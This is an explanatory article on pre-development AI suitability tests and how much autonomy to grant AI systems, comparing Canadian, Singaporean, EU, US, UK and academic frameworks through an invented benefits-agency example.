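# AI suitability tests: deciding whether to build an AI system and how much autonomy to give it

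## What a suitability test decides

An AI suitability test is a structured assessment that an organisation carries out before building an AI system. Its purpose is to decide whether to use AI for a task and, if so, how much the system may do without a person. The assessors weigh the harm the system could do against what people lose if nobody builds it. A hospital might run one before commissioning software to sort referral letters, or a bank before automating loan decisions.

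A suitability test has three possible verdicts. *Full autonomy* means the system acts without a person reviewing individual decisions. *Mixed control* means the system and a person share decisions; for instance, a clerk may have to approve each decision before it takes effect. *No AI* means the task stays with people or with rule-based software, in which programmers write every rule.

### Why the question comes before development

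Most AI testing starts after a model has been built, when engineers measure its accuracy, look for unfair results and try to break it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives developers and auditors a long catalogue of such checks, covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The catalogue helps an auditor judge whether a team has developed an application to adequate quality standards, but by then someone has already decided to develop it. The application could do well in all six areas and still be a poor answer to the problem, perhaps because a one-page form would have solved it.

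The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts the two kinds of assessment in order in its voluntary risk framework, which it is now revising. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation first maps the context: the system's purpose, its setting, the people it affects, and its likely benefits and costs. It then uses this knowledge to make an "initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. If it decides to proceed, it measures how the system performs.

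NIST's companion guidance, *Map*, tells organisations to look for alternatives without AI, or without any new technology, that would give more trustworthy results. Organisations may also consider not proceeding if mapping the risks proves prohibitively difficult. The decision should be independent of anyone with a financial or reputational stake in it, which is a good reason to decide early. Once a team has spent a year and a budget on a system, many people want to see it launched, and the cheap alternatives are usually no longer being considered.

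The drawback of deciding early is that nobody knows yet how accurate the system will be or how staff will use it. To deal with this, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) wants public agencies to adopt signals such as no-go criteria, and then to repeat the test throughout development, even after an initial yes. One of the four criteria in its "AI Fit Assessment" is the strength of the evidence that a given AI system works for the specific use.

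### The CSIRO pattern

An early statement of the idea under the name "AI suitability assessment" comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. For *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners, looking for patterns, the software engineering term for reusable solutions to recurring problems. They place the assessment in requirements engineering, the stage when a team works out what its software has to do.

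The catalogue's web entry, CSIRO's *AI Suitability Assessment*, addresses how to determine "whether to adopt AI in the design or not". The development team considers the system's purpose and context, whether enough data exist to train a model, how well the model performs, and what could result from its use. CSIRO expects the assessment to help the team confirm that AI adds value and find out whether it has the data and infrastructure to support the system. The drawbacks are that the assessment takes time and money, and the team may lack the expertise to do it properly.

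CSIRO also points out that a simpler method may be a better choice than AI. A heuristic, a rule of thumb that people write down and the software follows, can be easier and cheaper to develop, and its behaviour is easier to predict and explain. A library that wants to know which books to reorder may need only the rule "buy another copy when five readers are waiting", which anyone can read and object to. Lu and colleagues write that the simpler method is "oftentimes" better, while the web entry has "sometimes", and neither gives a count.

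The pattern gives little guidance on how to reach a decision. It lists factors but no weights or pass mark, so two teams could assess the same proposal and reach opposite answers without either making a mistake. One factor, how well the model performs, is hard to assess before building unless the team has a prototype or results from a similar system. CSIRO also frames the question as yes or no, and addresses autonomy only through a link to another pattern, the "AI mode switcher", a design feature that can move a running system into a more human-controlled state.

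### Levels of autonomy

A team that decides to build an AI system also needs a scale for how much autonomy to give it. A system's level of autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person approving each act or being able to stop it. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) uses four levels, which it traces to aviation research from 1987. The everyday cases in the table are illustrations.

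| Step | What the system may do | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Human support | It advises, and a person uses or ignores the advice | A navigation app suggests a route to a driver |
| Human in the loop | It acts if a person agrees | A banking app fills in a payment from a photographed bill and sends it when the customer taps "confirm" |
| Human on the loop | It acts unless a person vetoes | A car keeps itself in lane until the driver turns the wheel |
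| Human out of the loop | It acts with no human involvement | A spam filter diverts messages that nobody has looked at |

Human support, in the loop and on the loop are forms of mixed control, while out of the loop is full autonomy. The scale doesn't include the verdict of no AI, since even its top row has an AI system giving advice.

Having a person in the loop differs from having one on the loop in what happens when the person does nothing. A system with a person in the loop waits for approval, so no money moves if a bank's customer forgets to tap "confirm". With a person on the loop, the system continues unless the person intervenes, so a car keeps steering if its driver falls asleep. An organisation whose reviewers are overworked or often absent will therefore get very different results from the two arrangements, even with the same software and staff.

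People often disagree about where a real system belongs on the scale. The OECD surveyed people on the level of autonomy of seven example systems, with three options to choose from, and received 151 complete answers. On average, only 56% of respondents agreed on a system's level. Credit scoring, which an OECD presentation (2022) classes as human on the loop, was among the systems on which they agreed least.

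AI agents make this worse. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases or payment systems. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition, however. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the field also lacks a standard way to classify degrees of autonomy. It warns that very different agents therefore end up under the same rules, which create needless barriers for some and leave dangerous gaps in oversight for others.

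Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried to assess agents' autonomy from their code. Three raters scored ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, a popular software framework for agents. By consensus, the raters classified the agents in seven of the ten as never consulting the user. They agreed fairly well on that question, but poorly on what actions each application could take. Cihon and colleagues also compare an agent that asks permission after every mouse click with one that asks only after trying several ways of finding information. Which is more autonomous may depend on what they do between requests, not just on how often they ask. The term "human in the loop" therefore means little for an agent until somebody lists the actions that need approval.

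### An older question

Engineers were working on this problem long before today's AI agents. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and to what extent. It starts from the premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A pilot who watches an autopilot for six hours is doing a different job from one who flies the plane, and may be less able to take over after that time.

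So they judged a proposed level of automation first by its effects on the operator: whether it raises or lowers mental workload, whether the operator still knows what is going on, and whether the operator grows complacent or loses the skill to do the task by hand. They then considered the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions. When a person and a machine share control, the arrangement can be poor even if the machine is accurate, because the person who is supposed to catch the remaining errors may have stopped looking for them. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, is one form of this problem.

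### What a system can do and what it may do

A capable system does not have to be autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a decision developers make separately from capability. It describes one imaginary agent at five settings, keeping the model, the tools and the user's request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI the same. The settings differ in the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. With the user as operator, the agent suggests search queries while the user plans the work. With the user as consultant, the agent plans and does most of the work and comes back for feedback. A weak agent can also be highly autonomous, since one that can only run a calculator may safely work all day unsupervised.

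*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) turns the distinction into a procedure. Reviewers first rate what the system can do on a five-level scale, and the rating caps the autonomy it may receive. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether anyone can reverse the system's actions, and who is accountable for them. If the risk is unacceptable, they choose a lower level of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person starts every task and corrects any error directly. If the risk is unacceptable even at this level, the company should not deploy the application in its current form.

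Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil deliberately gives less autonomy than they could handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run a whole repair from a single request, but a person supervises it and approves consequential steps because a careless repair can corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but ExxonMobil limits it to giving advice because there is no independent record to check its outputs against, and nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues leave lessons from deployment to later papers, so it is too early to tell how much harm these limits prevent.

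A suitability test needs to consider reversibility separately, meaning whether someone can undo the effects of a wrong decision and how hard that would be. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, whereas the need for human approval depends on how designers set the system's autonomy. An approval step lets someone stop an irreversible act before it happens, but it doesn't make the act any easier to undo afterward.

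Separating what a system can do from what it should be allowed to do is also useful when the test comes before development. The capability of an unbuilt system has to be forecast, and models improve fast enough to make the forecast outdated. The considerations that decide what it should be allowed to do, such as how much harm a mistake would cause and who would be responsible for it, tend to change more slowly.

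### The benefits example

The tests can be compared using one example, an invented benefits agency with assumed figures. The agency carries out 100,000 reviews a year to find people it has overpaid, and it demands the money back. Sometimes it demands money from a person who owes nothing, and each of these wrong demands does $1,500 of harm on average.

The agency is considering three arrangements. An officer can do the review alone, which is the no-AI option. An AI system can do the review and send the demand without anyone checking it, which is full autonomy. Or the AI can do the review and an officer can check the result before any demand goes out, which is mixed control with a human in the loop.

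| Arrangement | Cost per review | Running cost per year | Reviews with a wrong demand | Wrong demands per year | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | $30 | $3.0 million | 4% | 4,000 | $6.0 million |
| AI alone | $1 | $0.1 million | 3% | 3,000 | $4.5 million |
| AI with officer checking | $13 | $1.3 million | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |

The last row has no error rate because the rate depends on how many of the AI's mistakes the officer notices and how many correct results the officer overturns. Adding a second check therefore does not always reduce errors.

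On the figures in the first two rows, the AI is clearly better than the officer because it costs far less and makes 1,000 fewer wrong demands a year. But $1,500 is an average, and the harm varies from person to person. One person phones the agency and clears up the mistake in a week, while another pays a debt that does not exist and falls behind on the rent. The agency can refund the second person's money, but if they lose their flat, it may not be able to get it back for them.

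### Five views

People who accept all of these figures can still disagree about what the agency should build. The first view is that a system should have less autonomy if its mistakes would be worse or harder to reverse. The second is that the agency must give a reason for using AI, and show that simpler methods fall short, before it builds anything. The third is that some uses should be ruled out however well the AI performs. The fourth is that the agency should build by default and correct problems later, because delay also harms people. The fifth is that the work should go to the officer, the AI or both together, depending on which performs best when measured.

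## View one: match autonomy to the possible harm

The case for this view starts with the cost of oversight. In the benefits example, an officer's check adds $12 to a review that costs $1 when the AI works alone. The AI makes three wrong demands in every hundred reviews, so an officer who caught all of them would prevent three mistakes for $1,200, or $400 each. The checks are worth that much if a wrong demand does $1,500 of harm, but not if it does only $100.

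Real officers miss some mistakes, which raises the break-even point above $400. Their attention is also limited, and an officer who has already approved 300 harmless actions that day may well approve a harmful one too. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale and can lead to alert fatigue.

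People who hold this view therefore want to sort AI systems by expected harm into impact levels, each with its own safeguards. They want a person involved where errors could be severe or irreversible, but would let low-risk uses go ahead without one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its checklist on human intervention recommends formal, fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and allows lighter arrangements where it is low (EDPS, 2026).

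### Canada's points system

The Canadian government has turned this idea into a scored questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets rules that federal institutions must follow when they use software to make or support decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that these rules may extend to AI agents.

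The benefits agency would still have to follow these rules if an officer made the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules also cover systems that recommend approval or denial to an officer. They might still apply if the agency replaced the AI with rule-based software, because such software is covered if it replaces someone's judgement. The guide exempts programs that only apply a clear legal test, such as a minimum age of 18.

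The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce that risk. A department fills it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
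| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw score out of 169. The score, converted to a percentage, puts the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines the safeguards. The last two columns below follow the directive's April 2023 text. A deputy head is the top civil servant in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

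| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system | Nobody specified |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | The system | Nobody specified |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | A person | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, permanent | A person | Treasury Board |

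The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), keeps the dividing line between Levels II and III. It adds that at Levels I and II, staff take part in quality assurance and can override the system. It also requires an assistant deputy minister to approve even Level I systems. Under the questionnaire's May 2026 guidance, human involvement still increases with the level.

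None of the four levels rules out using AI, but a Level IV project needs the Treasury Board's approval, which the board can refuse.

The weights are also a little surprising for a test of harm. Questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, carry more points than questions about impact, and reversibility accounts for only part of the 52 impact points. A project that scored the maximum for both impact and decision and zero everywhere else would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. No real project would score like that, but the example shows how much the result depends on things other than what happens to the person affected.

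### How mitigation can remove the officer

Suppose the benefits agency's system scores 95 out of 169 risk points. That is 56%, which puts it at Level III, so a person must make the final decision.

The agency then works on its mitigation score. If it earns at least 62 of the 77 available points, it meets the 80% threshold and the government deducts 15% from its raw score. That lowers the raw score from 95 to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, and the system falls to Level II. Under the 2023 text, the AI may then send demands without an officer.

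This result depends on using the reduced score to set the level, which the government's explanation doesn't state explicitly. It calls the score after any deduction the "current score", but ties the level to the project's "score percentage". The level is probably based on the current score, because the deduction would have no purpose if the raw score were used. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps staff prioritise active claims list the current score directly under the impact level. This is consistent with that reading but doesn't confirm it, because the project earned no deduction and its raw and current scores were both 30.

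A department can complete a new assessment with updated information, and it must complete one before launch. The agency could therefore start at Level III, improve its mitigation score during development and come out at Level II just before the system goes live. The guidance says that putting safeguards in place "does not alter the impact level", but this refers to the safeguards that the directive imposes once a department knows its level, which do not lower that level automatically.

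The deduction has some merit. It rewards departments for consulting people, keeping audit trails and setting up a way to appeal. It is also too small to move a very risky project down to Level II, since only Level III projects with raw scores from about 86 to 99 can drop that far.

But the agency gets either the full deduction or none of it, so it needs an officer for every decision with 61 mitigation points and for none with 62. It could also skip consultation entirely and still qualify, since the other mitigation questions are worth 67 points. Some measures that earn points have little to do with the harm in question. A privacy assessment, for example, protects claimants' records but doesn't help a person who receives a demand for money they don't owe. At Level II the agency must still have at least one qualified expert review the system and publish the findings, which is useful but doesn't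 replace having someone look at each case.

A separate problem is that the Government of Canada tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for a mitigation question, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for a risk question it can understate the risk. If 12 of the agency's 95 points depend on facts it hasn't established, such as how long the effects of a wrong demand last, its score falls to 83, or 49%, which puts the system at Level II without any mitigation.

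The second assessment should correct this if the agency has found the answers by then. Scoring every unknown at the maximum could push too many early projects into the top levels. A better rule might be to calculate the score both ways and, if the level differs, require the department to find the missing answers before it removes the officer.

### Singapore: probability and severity

The second edition of Singapore's general Model AI Governance Framework, published in 2020, offered organisations a much simpler tool, a two-by-two matrix. An organisation rates both the probability and the severity of harm as high or low, then uses the result to decide how closely people should be involved. A shop's product recommendations can run by themselves because a bad one does little harm. When severe harm is likely, there is a strong case for having a person approve each decision.

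Rating probability and severity separately preserves information that an average loses. In the benefits example, a 3% chance of $1,500 of harm and a three-in-100,000 chance of $1.5 million of harm both average $45 per review. The agency can plan for the first risk by setting aside money for refunds and complaints, but the second may ruin a few people's lives in ways that no refund can repair. The matrix puts the two risks in different boxes. However, it has no numerical cut-offs, so the agency would have to decide for itself whether 3% is low when it means 3,000 people a year.

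IMDA's framework for AI agents, which reached version 1.5 in May 2026, uses the same two quantities and lists the factors that affect each. It tells organisations to weigh the risks against the benefits before developing or deploying an agent. The right-hand column applies the framework's factors to the benefits agency.

| Factor | What it affects | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Low, since a mistake can take money from someone who has little |
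| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Income and family records |
| Range of actions | Impact | Reading files only, or also sending demands |
| Reversibility | Impact | The agency can refund money but may not be able to restore a lost flat |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | Leaks to outsiders, or hidden instructions in material from outside |
| Level of autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure, or planning its own review |
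| Task complexity | Likelihood | Irregular earnings are harder to assess than one duplicate payment |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | The agency may not see how a vendor's agent works |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent, or several that pass work to each other |

Autonomy is one of the factors in this list that determine the risk, but it is also what the organisation is trying to decide. The organisation therefore has to propose a design, assess it, and, if the risk is too high, change the design and assess it again. In Canada, by contrast, the process runs in one direction, from score to level to human involvement.

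IMDA also separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. A single scale of autonomy would hide one of the agency's options, which is to let the agent plan and carry out the whole review by itself but give it no means of sending a demand. A mistake would then leave an officer with a bad file instead of sending someone a wrong demand. IMDA adds that rule-based software suits some uses better, so the agency could also decide not to use AI. But like CSIRO's pattern, the framework has no weights or pass mark, and it leaves the hard part of the decision to the organisation.

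### Tiers within one system

IMDA includes the case of Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore that replaced its own IT help desk software with an AI agent. Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type in one of three tiers:

- About 60% of tickets are low in severity and fully reversible, such as password resets. The agent handles these without an engineer. It proposes a fix, the user who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, and a reviewer audits a selection of cases biweekly.
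- Another 30% are moderately serious and only partly reversible, such as failed connections between systems. The agent finds the probable cause and suggests a repair, but an engineer has to approve it.
- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of software into live use.

Dayos thus uses full autonomy, mixed control and no AI within one help desk. The Canadian questionnaire assigns a single level to a whole system, which can be too strict for easy cases and too lax for hard ones. The benefits agency could copy Dayos by letting the AI settle small, clear overpayments while officers handle cases where the claimant is already behind on the rent.

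However, sorting by type requires care. Dayos puts access requests in its lowest tier and permission changes in its highest, but a new employee's request for access to the payroll could fit either. The case is also weak evidence that tiers are safe. IMDA reports that Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for any tier, and Dayos sells the platform that its agent runs on.

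An agency can also limit a system's autonomy by outcome instead of by type of case. In *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, a system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Canada's visa triage system, which the government rated Level II. The system automates some positive findings on eligibility, while officers handle refusals and final decisions.

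For the benefits agency, this would mean letting the AI close a case when it finds no overpayment and sending every proposed demand to an officer. If one review in five leads to a demand, officers check 20,000 files a year instead of 100,000, and the cost of checking falls from $1.2 million to $240,000. The AI would wrongly clear some people, but that costs the agency money and doesn't harm the claimants. Canada's rule would seem to forbid this arrangement at Level III, because a person has to make the final decision even when it favors the claimant.

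### The HAIF matrix

The Canadian and Singaporean tests give little weight to whether an AI has done the job well before. *HAIF*, the Human–AI Integration Framework (Bara, 2026), makes that a formal part of the decision for teams that hand some of their work to AI. A team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has performed on this type of task so far.

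The ratings lead to one of four tiers or to a ban on AI for the task. At Tier 1, the AI only helps a person who does the work. At Tier 2, the AI does the work and a person reviews all of it before delivery (human in the loop). At Tier 3, people check a sample after delivery, starting with 20% if the team has no past data. At Tier 4, the AI works independently within set limits, and people handle exceptions and audit it periodically.

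| Task well defined? | Easy to verify? | AI's record on the task | Low cost of error | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
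| Low on either | Low on either | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1 pilot | Tier 1 pilot | No AI |

Bara recommends moving tasks up slowly and down quickly, because teams under pressure tend to hand over too much too soon. The recommended minimum is three work cycles without a critical error before a move from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five before Tier 3 and eight before Tier 4. A single critical error moves the task down immediately, and any team member can demote it without formal approval.

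A wrong demand for money counts as a high-cost error because Bara puts legal and financial consequences in that column. The agency's AI has never done these reviews, so its record is unproven and Bara's test rules out using AI. In Canada, the same proposal could qualify for full autonomy with 62 mitigation points.

An AI system assigned to the "no AI" tier may never get started, because its record can improve only through evidence from lower tiers, and there are none. The matrix offers a pilot when errors would do little or moderate harm, but not when they would do serious harm. One solution is to run the AI on old cases whose correct outcomes the agency already knows, which wouldn't affect anyone's money. The matrix doesn't include this kind of trial and should add it.

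Even if the agency managed to establish a good record, it could reach Tier 2 at most, because the matrix has a person do or review all work where an error would have a high cost, however mature the AI. Bara has not tested HAIF in the field and describes its thresholds as estimates. The invented software team that illustrates the method departs from the matrix by putting its user documentation in Tier 2. The AI's record there is only emerging and an error would have a medium cost, a combination the matrix places in Tier 1.

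### Accountability as a ceiling

A low chance of harm may not justify autonomy if nobody will be accountable for any harm that occurs. Zheng and colleagues, whose procedure at ExxonMobil limits an agent's autonomy according to its capability, add that an agent should not have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for.

Zheng and colleagues' scale of allowed autonomy has five levels, named for the human role: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off. The important change for accountability comes between "eyes on" and "mind on". With eyes on, the agent acts, but a person approves the action, can reverse it, or can limit the damage in some other way. A coding agent that saves its changes in a version history fits here because a programmer can restore the old version, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant may not fit. With mind on, people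 set the goal and the limits in advance and no longer supervise the steps, so a failure is more likely to come from a faulty design than from a slip during the work. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at "eyes on" or below.

Letting the benefits AI send demands by itself would put it at "mind on" or higher. The head of the agency would have to defend each wrong demand as the product of a system they had approved, with no officer to blame. If they wouldn't be willing to do that 3,000 times a year, the AI should have less autonomy.

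This rule works only alongside an assessment of harm, which ExxonMobil's procedure also requires. The managers who accept accountability are not the people who might lose their homes, and a reckless organisation may willingly accept a lot of accountability.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses. It allows high-risk uses but requires measures including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A third tier, which includes chatbots, has transparency rules so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act places few requirements on most other uses.

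Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. As *AllotNet* notes, one entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The entry also covers systems used to reclaim benefits, so the agency's system would be on the list. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. An AI that examines individual claimants' finances probably profiles them.

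Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises its fourth paragraph as requiring that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limitations and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop might satisfy it, although EU data protection law separately restricts significant decisions that involve no human. Canada's rule for Level III is stricter on this point, since a person must make every final decision.

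Classifying by use is simple, and it removes the incentive to collect points, because the agency can't leave the high-risk tier by improving its paperwork the way it could leave Level III in Canada. But the test is coarser. The Act puts a benefits system in the same tier whether its typical mistake costs a claimant $20 or $20,000.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties to December 2027 at the latest, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Iason's *Digital Omnibus AI Act* (2026), a consultancy's summary from June, the package adjusts the timelines and documentation but keeps the Act's risk-based logic. A later date gives the agency more time to comply but doesn't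 move its system into a lower tier.

### People make mistakes too

All of these tests examine the harm an AI could do, and critics object that the tests leave out how well people do the same task. If the benefits agency leaves the reviews to officers because wrong demands are so serious, it sends out 1,000 more wrong demands a year than it would with the AI and causes $1.5 million of extra harm. Serious mistakes are a reason to choose whichever arrangement makes the fewest, and the agency can't determine which one does from an impact level.

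The objection is largely right about how the tests work. Canadian departments have to state why they are automating and what performance they expect, but the risk questions can only add to the raw score. That score doesn't fall if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the department's officers. HAIF considers the AI's record but not the record of the people who do the work now.

Defenders of harm classes can reply that an average error rate doesn't show how errors cluster. Suppose the agency has 50 officers who each do 2,000 reviews a year. If one misunderstands a new rule and their error rate doubles for a month, about seven more people get a wrong demand. A software fault that doubles the AI's error rate for a month would send wrong demands to about 250 more people. This is a good reason for extra caution with a system that handles every case, but a badly written memo can also mislead all 50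 officers at once, and correcting one program is easier than retraining 50 people.

Before the system is built, the officers' 4% error rate is on record, while the AI's 3% is a forecast, often from people who want the project to go ahead. At that stage, the agency can estimate the harm from a wrong demand much more reliably than the AI's error rate. Claimants also have an interest in having somebody to argue with. *AllotNet* leaves the final decision to a human whom people can ask "why?", and a lower error rate doesn't replace that. This leaves open whether officers really exercise their own judgement when an AI has already given its answer.

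These replies support starting with strict limits more than keeping them permanently. Dayos plans to reconsider its top tier as safeguards improve and are proven in real use. HAIF's high-cost column never allows autonomy above Tier 2, which is harder to defend on grounds of harm alone. If the AI made fewer and milder mistakes than the officers for five years, the possible harm would be a reason not to leave the decisions to the officers.

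Harm classes are more useful for deciding how much evidence an organisation needs before it gives an AI more autonomy. A library could let software reorder its books after a one-week trial. The benefits agency would need to compare the AI with its officers on the same files, including enough of the rare cases where a wrong demand could make someone lose their home.

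## View two: require a reason for using AI before building it

A test based on harm starts with a proposed AI system and ends with a list of safeguards for it. When the benefits agency fills in Canada's questionnaire, it learns whether an officer must make the final decision and who must approve the project, but not whether a clearer form for reporting earnings would have prevented most of the overpayments. A system with no benefit would be rated Level I and could go ahead if it did no harm.

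People who hold the second view want the builder to show first that AI is better than the alternatives, including leaving things as they are. If the builder can't, they think AI shouldn't be used, even when the risk is small. Any AI system makes some mistakes, and people shouldn't have to put up with them if the system brings no benefit. Srinivasan and Laird (2025), in *To AI or Not to AI*, argue that most guidance for public agencies covers how to reduce AI's risks but not how to decide whether to use it. They criticize NIST's framework for this too, which is a little unfair, since it does include a go/no-go decision and a search for alternatives. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, also wants agencies to justify them in advance.

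California shows what can happen without such a comparison. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the state's Employment Development Department bought an AI system to detect fraudulent benefit claims. According to Srinivasan and Laird, the system led to 1.1 million claims being invalidated, more than half of them legitimate. They list other ways to reduce fraud, including rule-based checks, software that helps staff review claims faster, and two-factor authentication, which makes it harder to claim in somebody else's name. Nobody knows whether these would have worked better in California. But to compare them with the AI system, the department would have had to estimate how many honest claimants the system would flag, and that estimate alone might have been reason enough not to buy it.

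### Four steps for public agencies

Srinivasan and Laird's brief for the Center for Democracy and Technology sets out four steps for an agency. First, the agency chooses a problem, checks that it is serious, and records how things stand now and what it wants to achieve. Second, it lists possible solutions, including some without AI or without any technology. Third, in a step that includes the "AI Fit Assessment" mentioned earlier, it assesses whether the AI options are viable and compares them with the rest. Fourth, it publishes its reasoning in plain language, along with the main alternatives it considered.

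Setting the goal first matters because the best option can depend on it. Suppose the benefits agency discovers that half of its officers' wrong demands come from out-of-date earnings records, and that it could get fresh records from employers for $200,000 a year. Officers would then make 2,000 wrong demands a year, compared with the 3,000 forecast for the AI working alone. If the agency wants fewer wrong demands, officers with fresh records are the better choice. If it wants the lowest total of running costs and harm, the AI is better, at $4.6 million a year against $6.2 million. An agency that hadn't written down its goal could pick whichever goal favoured the system it already wanted. It might also overlook the option of giving the AI the fresh records.

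The AI Fit Assessment has four criteria, each with red flags.

| Criterion | What the agency examines | Example of a red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence base | Whether this system works for this use, and works better than the alternatives | AI seems helpful in general, but nobody can show that it serves the agency's goal |
| Data quality | Whether the data are accurate, representative and lawful to use | The data measure something else, such as use of public services in place of family stability |
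| Organisational readiness | Staff, infrastructure, long-term funding and support | Nobody on the staff can question a vendor's claims |
| Risk assessment | Possible harms and whether the agency can reduce them | The agency hasn't decided how much risk it will accept |

Srinivasan and Laird also consider it a red flag if a vendor refuses to answer the agency's questions, even if the reason is to protect trade secrets. Another red flag is using AI to predict social outcomes, such as whether someone will commit another crime, because they consider AI ineffective at this. The benefits agency's system avoids that problem because it looks at whether someone was overpaid last year, rather than predicting which claimants will cheat next year.

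The assessment has no pass mark. A red flag should stop work at least until the agency has done more research, but each agency writes its own scoring rubric, and one that is keen to use AI could write a lenient rubric. Virginia is stricter about requiring a reason for using AI. Its agencies may use AI only if they determine that it is the best of several solutions they considered.

Srinivasan and Laird treat even a yes as "yes, for now". An agency shouldn't keep a system just because it has already paid for it.

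### The UK government's advice

The UK Government's *Assessing if artificial intelligence is the right solution* (2019) told teams to look for plenty of data and a task so large and repetitive that a person would struggle with it. The current playbook for departments and other public bodies (UK Government, 2025) is stricter. It tells teams to start from what users need, then concentrate on problems that only AI can solve or where it has significant advantages over existing techniques. Teams should also weigh the costs and benefits and check that they have the skills and infrastructure to maintain the system.

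The benefits agency can't argue that AI is the only option, because its officers already handle all 100,000 reviews. It could argue that AI has a significant advantage, since AI working alone would save $2.9 million a year and make fewer wrong demands. But the UK Government also tells teams not to use AI on its own where it could harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a good business case wouldn't be enough to justify removing the officer.

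Most of this is advice that a determined team could ignore, but departments must put digital spending above £100,000 through an assurance board if the service is for the public, and above £1 million if it isn't. This gives somebody outside the team a chance to ask why a cheaper method won't do, though a team that switches on an AI feature in software it already pays for may never reach the threshold. The Scottish Government's *Decide whether AI is the right solution* says more bluntly that teams should ask whether a simpler solution could achieve the same outcome, and that deciding against AI can be the right decision.

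A team can make a quick version of the comparison using the matrix in *How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool* (2026), by the civic technology group mySociety. The matrix compares the effort of doing the work without AI with the effort of checking the AI's result.

| | Work is cheap without AI | Work is expensive without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is cheap to check** | Small benefit, which may grow with scale | Large benefit |
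| **Result is expensive to check** | Get a person to do it | Split the checking into smaller parts and try again |

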